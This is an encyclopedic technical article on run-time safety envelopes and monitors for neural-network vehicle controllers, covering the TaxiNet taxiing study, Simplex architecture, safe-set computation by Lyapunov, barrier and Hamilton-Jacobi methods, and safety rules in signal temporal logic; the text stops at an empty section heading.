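# Runtime safety envelopes and monitors for learned controllers in aircraft, road vehicles and underwater vehicles

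## Why learned vehicle controllers are run inside a safety envelope

A runtime safety envelope is a set of limits on what a vehicle may do that onboard software enforces while the vehicle operates. Engineers use these envelopes with controllers whose safety they cannot establish in advance, especially those that contain a trained neural network. A runtime monitor checks the vehicle's situation and the controller's commands against the limits. If a command would take the vehicle outside them, a simpler mechanism corrects the command or takes over. Designs of this kind are called run-time assurance.

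### A camera-steered aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing built for a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to steer an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the runway. A short handwritten steering law converts these two numbers into a steering angle. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules for finding a centreline in an image.

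Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a neural network that Boeing required to keep an aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway centreline. They ran about 4,000 thirty-second tests in a flight simulator, with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there. It met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

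The failures had ordinary causes. The network did badly in early-morning light, and it lost the markings where another runway crossed, about 1,450 m along. Its performance also rose and fell on clear afternoons, which the team eventually traced to the aircraft's own shadow in the image. The fluctuations disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. Every failure they had found went away when they gave the steering law the true position instead of the network's estimate.

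Retraining improved the network, and the best new version met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Fremont and colleagues still judged this clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. More training also did not reliably help. One retrained network's success rate fell from 82% of runs to 73% after further training with extra pictures of the runway intersection.

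### What testing and proof leave open

A simulation campaign can find only failures that occur under the conditions its designers chose to simulate. Fremont's team varied the aircraft's starting position and orientation, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. They found the shadow problem because they varied the clouds and the time of day. They did not simulate a dirty lens, so they could not have found failures caused by one.

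Physical trials alone would take too long to show that an autonomous system is safe. DARPA (2017) noted that showing such a system to be as safe as its human-operated equivalent would take millions of trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gives very little confidence about rare, severe events. Trials could not show that a system meets the requirement in commercial aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly without pause for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

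The figure applies to each kind of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it by taking an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together and dividing it among an assumed hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The current US guidance on showing compliance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 circular. For conventional equipment, manufacturers calculate probabilities this small from the known failure rates of redundant parts. A neural network has no known failure rate of this kind, and duplicating it does not help, because a shadow that causes an error in one copy causes the same error in all of them.

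Mathematical proof could in principle cover cases that trials cannot, but it is difficult to apply to perception networks. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath) attributes this to the networks' size, their sensitivity to small changes in the environment, and the lack of a formal specification to verify them against. For example, the taxiing network analysed in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and took in colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

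Researchers who wanted proofs therefore simplified the problem. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reduced the images to 8 by 16 pixels and the network to 32 hidden units, partly so that a verification tool could handle it quickly. A proof about the whole control loop also needs a mathematical model of the picture the camera would deliver from each position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a second neural network, which generates runway pictures, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) used a more compact camera model. Such a proof holds only for the pictures the camera model can produce, so it doesn't cover the aircraft's shadow if the model never draws one.

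Verification tools have since improved. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues cite verification methods that now work on networks of the size vehicles use for control and perception, and a closed-loop safety proof for a learned emergency-braking controller. But they describe complete verification of realistic learned pipelines as still infeasible.

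Learned controllers are also hard to certify. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to show that the software implements its requirements and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, because code that no test reached may contain a function nobody asked for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, observed that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to a requirement. The code is mostly multiplication and addition, and almost any image exercises nearly all of it, so it passes the coverage measurement, but the result shows nothing about how the network behaves.

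SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) explains why existing standards do not work reliably for AI. SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have a joint committee that has been writing a standard for machine learning, ED-324. They released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

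### One command, from proposal to actuator

Run-time assurance starts from the assumption that the learned controller will sometimes be wrong, and arranges for the vehicle to come through it. The taxiing aircraft can supply the vocabulary. Its *state* is the set of numbers needed to predict its motion, here the cross-track error *p* and the heading error *θ*. The *command* is the steering angle *φ*. The *dynamics* are the equations that give the next state from the present state and the command. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses these, for a Cessna taxiing at a speed *v* of 5 m/s, with *L* the distance between front and rear wheels and Δ*t* a short time step:

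*p* ← *p* + *v* Δ*t* sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*) Δ*t* tan *φ*

The steering law in that work is *φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*. The network and the steering law form the *primary controller*, a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe. The *backup controller* is a simpler, trusted controller that brings the vehicle to one of a small set of known safe states, called the *backup set*. For a taxiing aircraft, the backup controller could apply the brakes, because a stationary aircraft stays on the runway. The backup set would then be the states in which the aircraft is stopped on the runway.

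Suppose an aircraft is rolling along a runway at 5 m/s with its nose pointing 10° towards the edge, so that it drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s. If the brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second (an assumed figure), it rolls 6.25 m before stopping and ends up 1.1 m closer to the edge. Every position on the pavement belongs to the *constraint set*, the states that break no safety rule at this moment. But if braking is the only remedy, an aircraft half a metre from the edge at that speed and angle will leave the runway. It is therefore outside the *safe set*, the states from which the vehicle can obey the rules from now on, given its dynamics and a suitable controller. A half-second delay before the brakes take effect adds another 0.4 m of sideways drift. The *safety envelope*, the boundary actually enforced, therefore has to lie about 1.5 m inside the edge at this speed and heading, and further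 in to allow for errors in the measured position.

On a clear afternoon, the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline and 4 m to the right of it, but the shadow leads the network to report 4 m to the left. The steering law therefore proposes a right turn, exactly as sharp as the left turn it should have proposed. In the scheme that Hobbs and colleagues describe, this steering angle is only a desired command. It goes to the monitor along with the aircraft's state, which the monitor has to get from a source other than the misled network, such as satellite positioning. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft. As long as the predicted position is inside the envelope, the command passes unaltered to the actuator that turns the wheel, so the aircraft begins to veer right. Some moments later, the prediction crosses the boundary, and the backup controller's braking command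 goes to the actuators instead.

Other designs, called safety filters, change the command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues treat both kinds as a rule that takes the vehicle's state and the desired command and outputs an actual command. That output must keep the vehicle safe and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the desired command.

### What the safety argument rests on

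The argument about the runway's edge and the brakes does not depend on the network. This is central to run-time assurance, where the safety case is based on the monitor and the backup controller. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain the primary controller without redoing the safety case, and a more complex primary controller does not make the case harder to establish. Fremont's team trained a series of networks, one of which turned out worse than its predecessor. If the safety case had depended on the network, each network would have needed a new case.

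However, a monitor is independent of the network only if it is designed to be. Cofer lists several things a monitor can check, including the network's internal activity, where certain patterns are associated with poor performance. A monitor that checks internal activity is specific to one trained network and presumably has to be reworked after every retraining.

A safety envelope depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. On a wet runway where the brakes work half as well, the aircraft in the example slides 2.2 m towards the edge while stopping, so a boundary 1.5 m inside the edge no longer protects it. The envelope also depends on adequate sensing. TaxiNet's failures all came from the network's estimates, so a monitor relying on those same estimates would have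 allowed the wrong turns. Finally, the backup has to work from every state in which the monitor may switch to it, which is easier to arrange for an aircraft on the ground than for one in the air, which cannot stop.

In his slides, Cofer questions whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They seem able to for position on a runway, because satellite navigation provides an independent check. It is much less clear what the simple check would be for a task such as recognising a pedestrian.

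Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add confidence, and say the primary controller must still merit some confidence without it. If the primary controller heads out of the envelope once an hour, the monitor and backup can fail at most once in a billion interventions to meet the aviation target. If it does so only once in a thousand hours, the requirement relaxes to one failure in a million interventions. Frequent interventions also disrupt operations, for example when an aircraft keeps stopping on a runway and gets in the way. Run-time assurance adds components that can fail, evidence to gather for certification and openings for a cyberattack, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it wherever a simple controller would meet the requirements.

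### From factory upgrades to learned vehicles

This design predates its use with neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, addressed factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The standard safeguard was to run identical programs on several computers that voted on the output, which led to what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the vote cancels any improvement, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Their Simplex architecture lets a new controller and a trusted one give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements. In its now classical form, a decision module switches to the trusted controller when the new one is at risk of violating those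 requirements. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. A retrained network is the same sort of upgrade, with the added problem that nobody can read the new version to see what changed.

The standards organisation ASTM applied the pattern to unmanned aircraft in F3269-17, a standard for bounding the flight behaviour of aircraft that contain "complex functions". Cofer counts learned components among these functions. The hope, according to his slides, is that regulators will let developers keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle.

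DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August 2017, arguing that existing approaches to assurance assumed a system does not learn or evolve once deployed. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, the aim is "continual assurance", in which evidence of safety is provisional at design time and operators keep monitoring and updating it as the system and its surroundings change. The programme was also meant to produce publicly available tools. Its test cases included vehicles in the air, on land and under water, and Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accordingly reports evaluating monitors on airport images, a self-driving simulator and an autonomous underwater vehicle. By September 2020 the programme had reached a second phase, in which Cofer's group worked on collision avoidance between aircraft.

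Nine years after that announcement, researchers treat enforcement during operation as a companion to testing and proof. In the scheme that Zheng and colleagues propose, testing finds the conditions under which the learned controller fails and helps to set the thresholds at which a monitor should act. Verification supplies the properties that must hold, and the monitors and constraints derived from them. A Simplex-style layer then applies these thresholds, monitors and constraints while the vehicle runs, because even thorough testing and verification leave a "residual assurance gap" in open environments. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. Designers can make the learned controller as capable as they can, but its commands reach the vehicle only while the conditions for trusting it hold. They present the scheme as a research agenda and note that a threshold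 that comes from testing remains an empirical estimate, even when the monitor that applies it has been proved correct.

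## Computing which states are safe

### Obeying the rules now and obeying them later

The taxiing aircraft half a metre from the runway's edge was in the constraint set but outside the safe set. To compute these sets, engineers write each safety rule as a function of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive while the vehicle obeys the rule. The constraint set contains every state in which all these functions are at least zero. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 m from a lead aircraft at the same altitude, so the function is the distance between them in metres minus 30.

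A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside the set stays inside it for as long as that controller runs. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies within the constraint set. It depends on the controller, so a car that brakes at full force has a larger safe set than one that brakes gently on the same road.

A set of states is *control invariant* if some controller can keep the vehicle inside it using commands the actuators can deliver. The largest control invariant set within the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. No safety envelope can be larger, because from any state outside the kernel the vehicle will eventually violate a constraint whatever the controller does.

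### A vehicle and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues work out the viability kernel exactly for a vehicle moving along a line towards a wall. The position *x*₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it. The velocity *x*₂ is positive towards the wall, and the controller chooses an acceleration *u* between −1 and 1. The only rule is that *x*₁ must not exceed zero.

An approaching vehicle can do nothing better than brake fully, with *u* = −1. From a speed of *x*₂ it then takes *x*₂ seconds to stop and covers a distance of *x*₂²/2. It avoids the wall if this distance is no greater than the gap, which is −*x*₁. For *x*₂ above zero, the safe set is therefore

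*h*(*x*) = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0.

A vehicle that is stationary or moving away is safe anywhere in front of the wall.

At *x*₁ = −8 the speed limit is √16 = 4, and a vehicle at that speed comes to rest touching the wall. At a speed of 5 the vehicle needs 12.5 units to stop and has only 8. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after two seconds at a speed of 3. The collision was unavoidable from the start, although the vehicle breaks no rule until it hits the wall.

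Nagumo's theorem gives a way to check a proposed safe set without following whole trajectories. Under some smoothness conditions, the set where *h* ≥ 0 is forward invariant if *h* is not decreasing at any point where *h* = 0. In this example *h* changes at a rate of −2*x*₂(1 + *u*), which is zero under full braking and negative under any weaker command, so full braking is the only safe command for a vehicle approaching on the boundary. Safety filters that correct commands build on Nagumo's condition.

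### Sets computed beforehand

Once engineers have a formula for *h*, the monitor only has to evaluate it at the current state. Hobbs and colleagues call a set defined by such a formula *explicit*. Finding the formula is harder, because few vehicles are as simple as the one approaching the wall.

One approach uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never increases under a given controller. If it starts below some level, it stays below that level. Hobbs and colleagues apply this to a mass on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

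*V*(*x*) = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

The rate of change of *V* is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is never positive. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square, so the ellipse is a safe set. But it is conservative, meaning that it leaves out some harmless states, and it covers only about 69% of the square. For example, a mass released from rest at 0.95 never leaves the square, but *V* is 1.08 there, so a monitor using the ellipse would reject that state.

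A barrier certificate has to meet weaker conditions than a Lyapunov function. Its sign separates safe from unsafe states and its behaviour at the boundary rules out a crossing, but it need not fall steadily everywhere else. When the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for both kinds of function by sum-of-squares optimization, which relies on the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares cannot be negative. The expression 0.2*x*₁² + 2*x*₂² from the spring example is already in this form. In general, engineers choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and the optimizer looks for values that turn every required inequality into a sum of squares. Finding such values amounts to a proof, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

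Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the states that break a rule and works backwards to find every state from which something could force the vehicle into them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. It treats the problem as a game in which one aircraft tries to keep its distance and the other tries to close it, with the advantage of responding instantly to whatever the first does. Wind can replace the pursuer in the same calculation. Although wind does not react to the pilot, the calculation must cover the worst possible sequence of gusts.

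The result of the game is a value for every state: the smallest safety margin the vehicle will meet if it steers as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. Let *g*(*x*) be the margin at state *x*, *u* the command and *d* the disturbance, and divide time into steps up to a final step *K*. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule for computing the value as

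*V*(*x*, *k*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(next state, *k* + 1) },

starting from *V*(*x*, *K*) = *g*(*x*) and working back one step at a time. States with a positive value are safe until step *K*. That may not be long enough. A calculation covering one second would accept the vehicle at −8 with a speed of 5, which hits the wall after two. The calculation has to continue until the safe set stops shrinking.

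This method handles nonlinear dynamics and sets of any shape, and it also produces the best command at every state, which can serve as the backup controller. However, it requires a lot of computation, because conventional solvers store the value at each point of a grid covering the state space. For a pursuit between two aircraft, *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 grid points along each of three state variables, or 531,441 points. The wingman example has eight state variables and would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ points at the same resolution. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at around five variables.

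The structure of a problem sometimes makes the safe states easier to compute. Two aircraft, each with a position and a heading, have six variables between them, but a collision depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three. Bansal and colleagues also describe splitting a system into smaller subsystems and solving each separately, although many vehicles do not divide so neatly.

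### Sets checked while the vehicle runs

A monitor can also test the current state without any formula for the safe set, by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state. Let Φ(*t*; *x*) be the state the vehicle reaches after *t* seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from *x*. Let *b* be a function that is zero or positive in the backup set. The *implicit* safe set is then

*S* = { *x* : *g*(Φ(*t*; *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *t* from 0 to *T*, and *b*(Φ(*T*; *x*)) ≥ 0 }.

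In words, the manoeuvre must break no rule for *T* seconds and end in the backup set. A simulation lasting a few seconds can establish safety for all time because the backup controller keeps the vehicle in the backup set once it arrives. For the same reason, *S* is forward invariant, since a vehicle partway through a successful manoeuvre can complete the rest and is therefore still in *S*.

For the vehicle and the wall, the backup manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup set contains every state in which the vehicle is in front of the wall and either stationary or moving away. A simulated vehicle that starts at −8 with a speed of 4 towards the wall stops at the wall after four seconds, so it passes the test if *T* is at least 4. If *T* is 3, the vehicle fails at any speed above 3 towards the wall, even from a thousand units away. A short horizon therefore makes an implicit set smaller than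 necessary, but it makes a set from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation too large.

The two approaches can be combined, because any explicit safe set can serve as a backup set. In the spring example, the mass released at 0.95 enters the ellipse within half a second and never leaves the permitted square. A monitor that simulates that half-second accepts the state, which a check against the ellipse alone would reject. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation done in advance and computation done on board, because a larger backup set needs a shorter simulation.

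Simulating one trajectory is feasible even for a vehicle with many state variables, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) chose an implicit set for a modified F-16 in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They considered this system too complex for Hamilton-Jacobi methods. Implicit sets are also easier to adapt, because engineers can update the simulation when the vehicle's load or surroundings change instead of recomputing a whole set.

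However, an implicit set is only as large as its backup manoeuvre allows. If the manoeuvre is braking in a straight line, the monitor rejects states from which the car could still swerve round the obstacle. Aircraft, road vehicles and underwater vehicles use different manoeuvres and backup sets. The test also depends on an accurate forecast, and forecasts usually become less accurate as *T* increases.

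### Disturbances, model error and gaps between checks

The discussion so far assumes that the vehicle behaves exactly as its equations predict. To allow for wind, currents and modelling errors, engineers add a disturbance to the equations and assume a limit on its size. A set is *robustly* forward invariant if the controller keeps the vehicle inside it under every disturbance within that limit.

Suppose something can push the vehicle towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.2. In the worst case, full braking then decelerates the vehicle at only 0.8, and the safe set for an approaching vehicle shrinks to −1.6*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0. At *x*₁ = −8, the maximum safe speed falls from 4 to about 3.6. A push stronger than 0.2 would void the guarantee, so the assumed limit is part of the safety case.

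Implicit sets need a different correction, because the monitor cannot simulate a disturbance it does not know. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate the backup manoeuvre without the disturbance and surround the result with a tube wide enough to contain every disturbed trajectory. They then require a safety margin along the whole tube and at its end. If the disturbance is no larger than *ξ*, their general formula for the tube's radius after *τ* seconds is

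*δ*(*τ*) = (*ξ*/*L*)(e^(*Lτ*) − 1),

where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the vehicle under the backup controller, a measure of how quickly nearby trajectories can separate.

The radius grows exponentially with time, so it soon becomes too large. For the vehicle and the wall, *L* is 1, and with a disturbance of 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 0.17 after one second and 14.7 after five. An extra acceleration of 0.1 can displace the vehicle by only 1.25 units in five seconds, so the monitor would reject many safe states. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that tighter bounds exist for linear systems and for backup manoeuvres that draw neighbouring trajectories together. In the second case, the radius levels off.

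A vehicle can also estimate the disturbance while it is moving. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator that compares the vehicle's actual motion with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to the disturbance. The monitor then includes this estimate when it simulates the backup manoeuvre, so it needs a margin only for the remaining uncertainty. For example, if a disturbance never exceeds 1 and never changes by more than 0.1 per second, the bound on the estimation error falls from 1 to about 0.05 with an estimator gain of 2. The gain sets how quickly the estimate responds. The proof requires known limits on the disturbance's size and rate of change, and this estimator also assumes perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state. A sudden gust could exceed the rate limit even if it is no stronger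 than expected.

The simulation introduces another error because it produces a finite list of points, while the formula for *S* covers every instant. A vehicle could clip an obstacle between two points that both pass the test. *SafeSpace* (2026) therefore describes the set checked at discrete times as a relaxation of the true implicit set, meaning that it can contain extra states. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes. For a strict guarantee, engineers can add a margin based on how far the vehicle could travel in half a time step, since every instant lies within half a step of a check. If a car never exceeds 20 m/s and the simulated manoeuvre is checked every 0.1 s, the margin is about 1 m.

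A monitor can compute a set that contains every state the vehicle might reach, instead of padding a single trajectory. Engineers deliberately overestimate this *forward reachable set*, so that if it doesn't overlap an obstacle, the vehicle won't hit that obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a technique that, for suitable systems, finds a box enclosing the set from one simulation with twice the usual number of variables. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) describe a monitor that computes reachable sets on board a one-tenth-scale car. The monitor projects the effect of the primary controller's command over a short horizon, allowing for uncertainty in the sensors and the model, and switches to a safety controller if the resulting set overlaps an obstacle. They assume that another moving car will keep its speed and direction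 over this horizon, so a car that brakes or swerves may leave its predicted region.

### When the safe set is a neural network

Researchers have tried to avoid the limits of grids by training a neural network to represent the value function. DeepReach, an early method of this kind, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that approximation errors may cause a learned safe set to include unsafe states. A monitor that relies on the network would then allow the vehicle to enter them.

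Givens and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training objective. DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally, although classifying a safe state as unsafe only causes an unnecessary intervention. Their method, ConDR, trains the network to solve a slightly conservative version of the equation, shifted by a margin *ε*. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, and that over a horizon of *τ* it underestimates the true value by at most *ετ*.

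The networks were compared with a known solution for the six-variable form of the two-aircraft pursuit. DeepReach's network classed 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR's. But ConDR's network also classed 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's share.

The improvement in simulated flight was much smaller. The aircraft started from states verified as safe and faced a pursuer trained to cause collisions. It collided in 16% of runs without a filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. One likely reason is that the filter lets the aircraft stay on course until it reaches the boundary of the learned set, so the aircraft spends time where small errors matter most. A low error rate across the whole state space is therefore weak evidence that a filter will prevent collisions. ConDR did better on the three-variable form, reducing collisions from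 21.5% to 0.4% against the same kind of pursuer.

The proof about the exact solution does not apply to the trained network. Givens and colleagues show that engineers could restore the guarantee if they knew the network's worst violation of the equation over every state and tightened its threshold accordingly. In practice, Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points and could conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the violation stays below a certain bound on 99% of the states and times they sampled from. The bound does not limit the violation in the remaining 1%, so the result does not prove that the set is safe.

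The margin *ε* can also absorb some error in the vehicle model. In tests with wrong aircraft speeds, ConDR's collision rate stayed roughly level until the relative speed error reached about *ε*, so a margin of 0.02 covered an error of about 2%. Larger margins tolerated larger errors but made the learned set less accurate.

A full proof is possible when the network is small. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, for systems with two to six state variables. The verifier checks across the entire state space that every state the network labels safe obeys the rules, and that one step of the backup controller from any such state leads to another state labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes with that state added to the data.

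These verified sets can be conservative. For a pendulum, they contained 97% of the states from which the backup controller avoids a violation, but only 45% for a pole balanced on a cart and 62% for a model car with four state variables. An earlier training method failed to produce any verified set for the car within 150 minutes.

The proof also relies on a second neural network that imitates the vehicle under the backup controller. The verifier analyzes this network, and the guarantee assumes that the imitation is exact throughout the safe set. Clement and colleagues suggest that an added margin could account for errors in the imitation. Their car model also assumes a free corridor of constant width, so the proof does not cover a corridor that narrows as the car approaches an obstacle.

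They nevertheless tested the car among obstacles, in five simulated runs with a steering delay and other disturbances. The car collided in all five runs under the primary controller and in four under the backup controller alone, but in none when the filter switched between them. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average. It also applied the brakes whenever the car's predicted state fell outside the verified set. The proof does not cover this braking, which may account for some of the success. A one-tenth-scale physical car then drove round six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

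Feng and colleagues work at a far larger scale, with benchmark problems of up to 80 state variables. Their method trains the network backwards from the final time step, one block of steps at a time, and freezes each block before training the preceding one. To find the safest command at a state, it compares the outcomes of each control's highest and lowest settings, because the safest command in the systems they consider is almost always at one extreme. For a small race car, they also trained a filter that takes in more than 16,000 sensor values, and it transferred to a physical car. Their evidence is that the networks perform well in experiments. No verifier in Clement and colleagues' study handled more than six variables, so the largest learned sets involve far more variables than the sets that anyone can prove safe in this way.

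### Safe sets from measurements

All these methods need a model or simulator of the vehicle, but for some vehicles engineers have only recorded data. Data alone cannot establish how the vehicle behaves between the recorded points, so a proof also needs an assumption about the dynamics. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) uses pairs of successive states and an assumed limit on how sharply the vehicle's response can vary from one state to another. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) assumes that the form of the dynamics is known but the parameters are not. It keeps all parameter values consistent with the noisy measurements and requires the safe set to be invariant for every one of them. Both guarantees hold with certainty if their assumptions are true, but the data cannot fully confirm those assumptions.

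Other methods guarantee safety only with a certain probability. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction, which compares a model's predictions with fresh measurements to produce error bars that hold with a chosen probability. A reachability calculation then checks that the vehicle stays safe anywhere within those error bars. They tested the approach on seven control problems, including lane following and drone control.

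A probability of this kind applies only to situations like those that produced the data. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates reachable sets so that, with high confidence, a new trajectory stays inside them with a chosen probability. The calibration trajectories come from a particular controller, and the guarantee does not extend to the different states that another controller would reach. Engineers therefore have to revisit the calibration each time they retrain the network, which is work that run-time assurance is meant to spare them.

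## Writing safety rules that a monitor can check

Every method for computing a safe set starts from a rule already written as a function of the vehicle's state. Hazards are usually first described in words, such as "the aircraft leaves the runway", and engineers have to turn these descriptions into conditions on quantities the vehicle can measure.

### From a hazard to a formula

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) derives a safety rule for a taxiing aircraft from a chain of events. The chain can start with a controller that steers away for no reason, or with centreline markings that the camera cannot see. The aircraft then strays further from the centreline than the allowed offset, and may run off the side of the runway. Exceeding the offset is the useful event to monitor because it comes before the accident, has many possible causes and depends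 on one measurable quantity, the cross-track error.

Each chain applies to a particular situation, and their chain is for an aircraft moving at 25 knots (about 13 m/s) on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind. With the braking assumed earlier, the aircraft would need 41 m to stop from that speed, compared with 6.25 m from a taxi speed of 5 m/s. A limit that suits the taxi speed would therefore be too loose at 25 knots.

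Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may behave over time. Its basic elements are comparisons, such as *d* > 30 for a separation of *d* metres. The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and a subscript gives the time window in seconds. The rule that two aircraft stay more than 30 m apart for the next five seconds becomes

□₀₋₅ (*d* > 30).

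A minimum following distance for cars has the same form, with a limit that depends on speed.

The centreline rule takes more work. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* includes the requirement that the aircraft "will be guided towards the center of the runway", which contains neither a distance nor a deadline. Boeing's requirement supplied the distance of 1.5 m, and Fremont and colleagues added ten seconds for the aircraft to get there. For their thirty-second tests, with *p* as the cross-track error in metres, the rule is

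□₁₀₋₃₀ (|*p*| < 1.5).

The third example combines both operators. An underwater vehicle that loses the pipeline it is following must find it again within a set time, here assumed to be a minute:

□ (lost → ◇₀₋₆₀ found).

The arrow means "if … then", so the rule demands nothing while the pipeline is in view.

It is easy to write a formula that differs from the sentence behind it. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, want an alarm when a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. Their printed formula requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, within nine seconds, and requires this at every moment. Read literally, a steady error of 9° violates the rule, because it is neither above 10° nor at most 8°. A version closer to the intention applies only once the error has exceeded 10°:

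□ (|*θ*| > 10° → ◇₀₋₉ |*θ*| ≤ 8°).

### The margin by which a rule holds

A formula can give a number as well as a yes or no. This number, the *robustness value*, is the margin by which the rule holds, or fails if the number is negative. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) define it for each part of a formula in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. The robustness of *d* > 30 is *d* − 30. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

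Suppose the separation between two aircraft, measured once a second, is 41, 37, 34, 32, 33 and 36 m. The margins above 30 m are 11, 7, 4, 2, 3 and 6 m, so the robustness of the five-second rule is the smallest of these, 2 m. If the fourth reading had been 28 m, the robustness would have been −2 m. If a rule limits both cross-track error and heading error, its robustness is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in degrees, which means little unless the engineer first scales the two to be comparable.

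A positive value also does not guarantee safety. In the earlier example, the vehicle 8 units from the wall and moving at a speed of 5 had a positive margin but could no longer stop in time. To prevent a violation, a monitor must therefore apply the formula to a predicted trajectory. If that trajectory is the simulated backup manoeuvre and the formula is "always *g* ≥ 0", the robustness is the smallest margin along the manoeuvre. Checking that this margin is at least zero is the first half of the test for an implicit safe set.

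### Verdicts on an unfinished record

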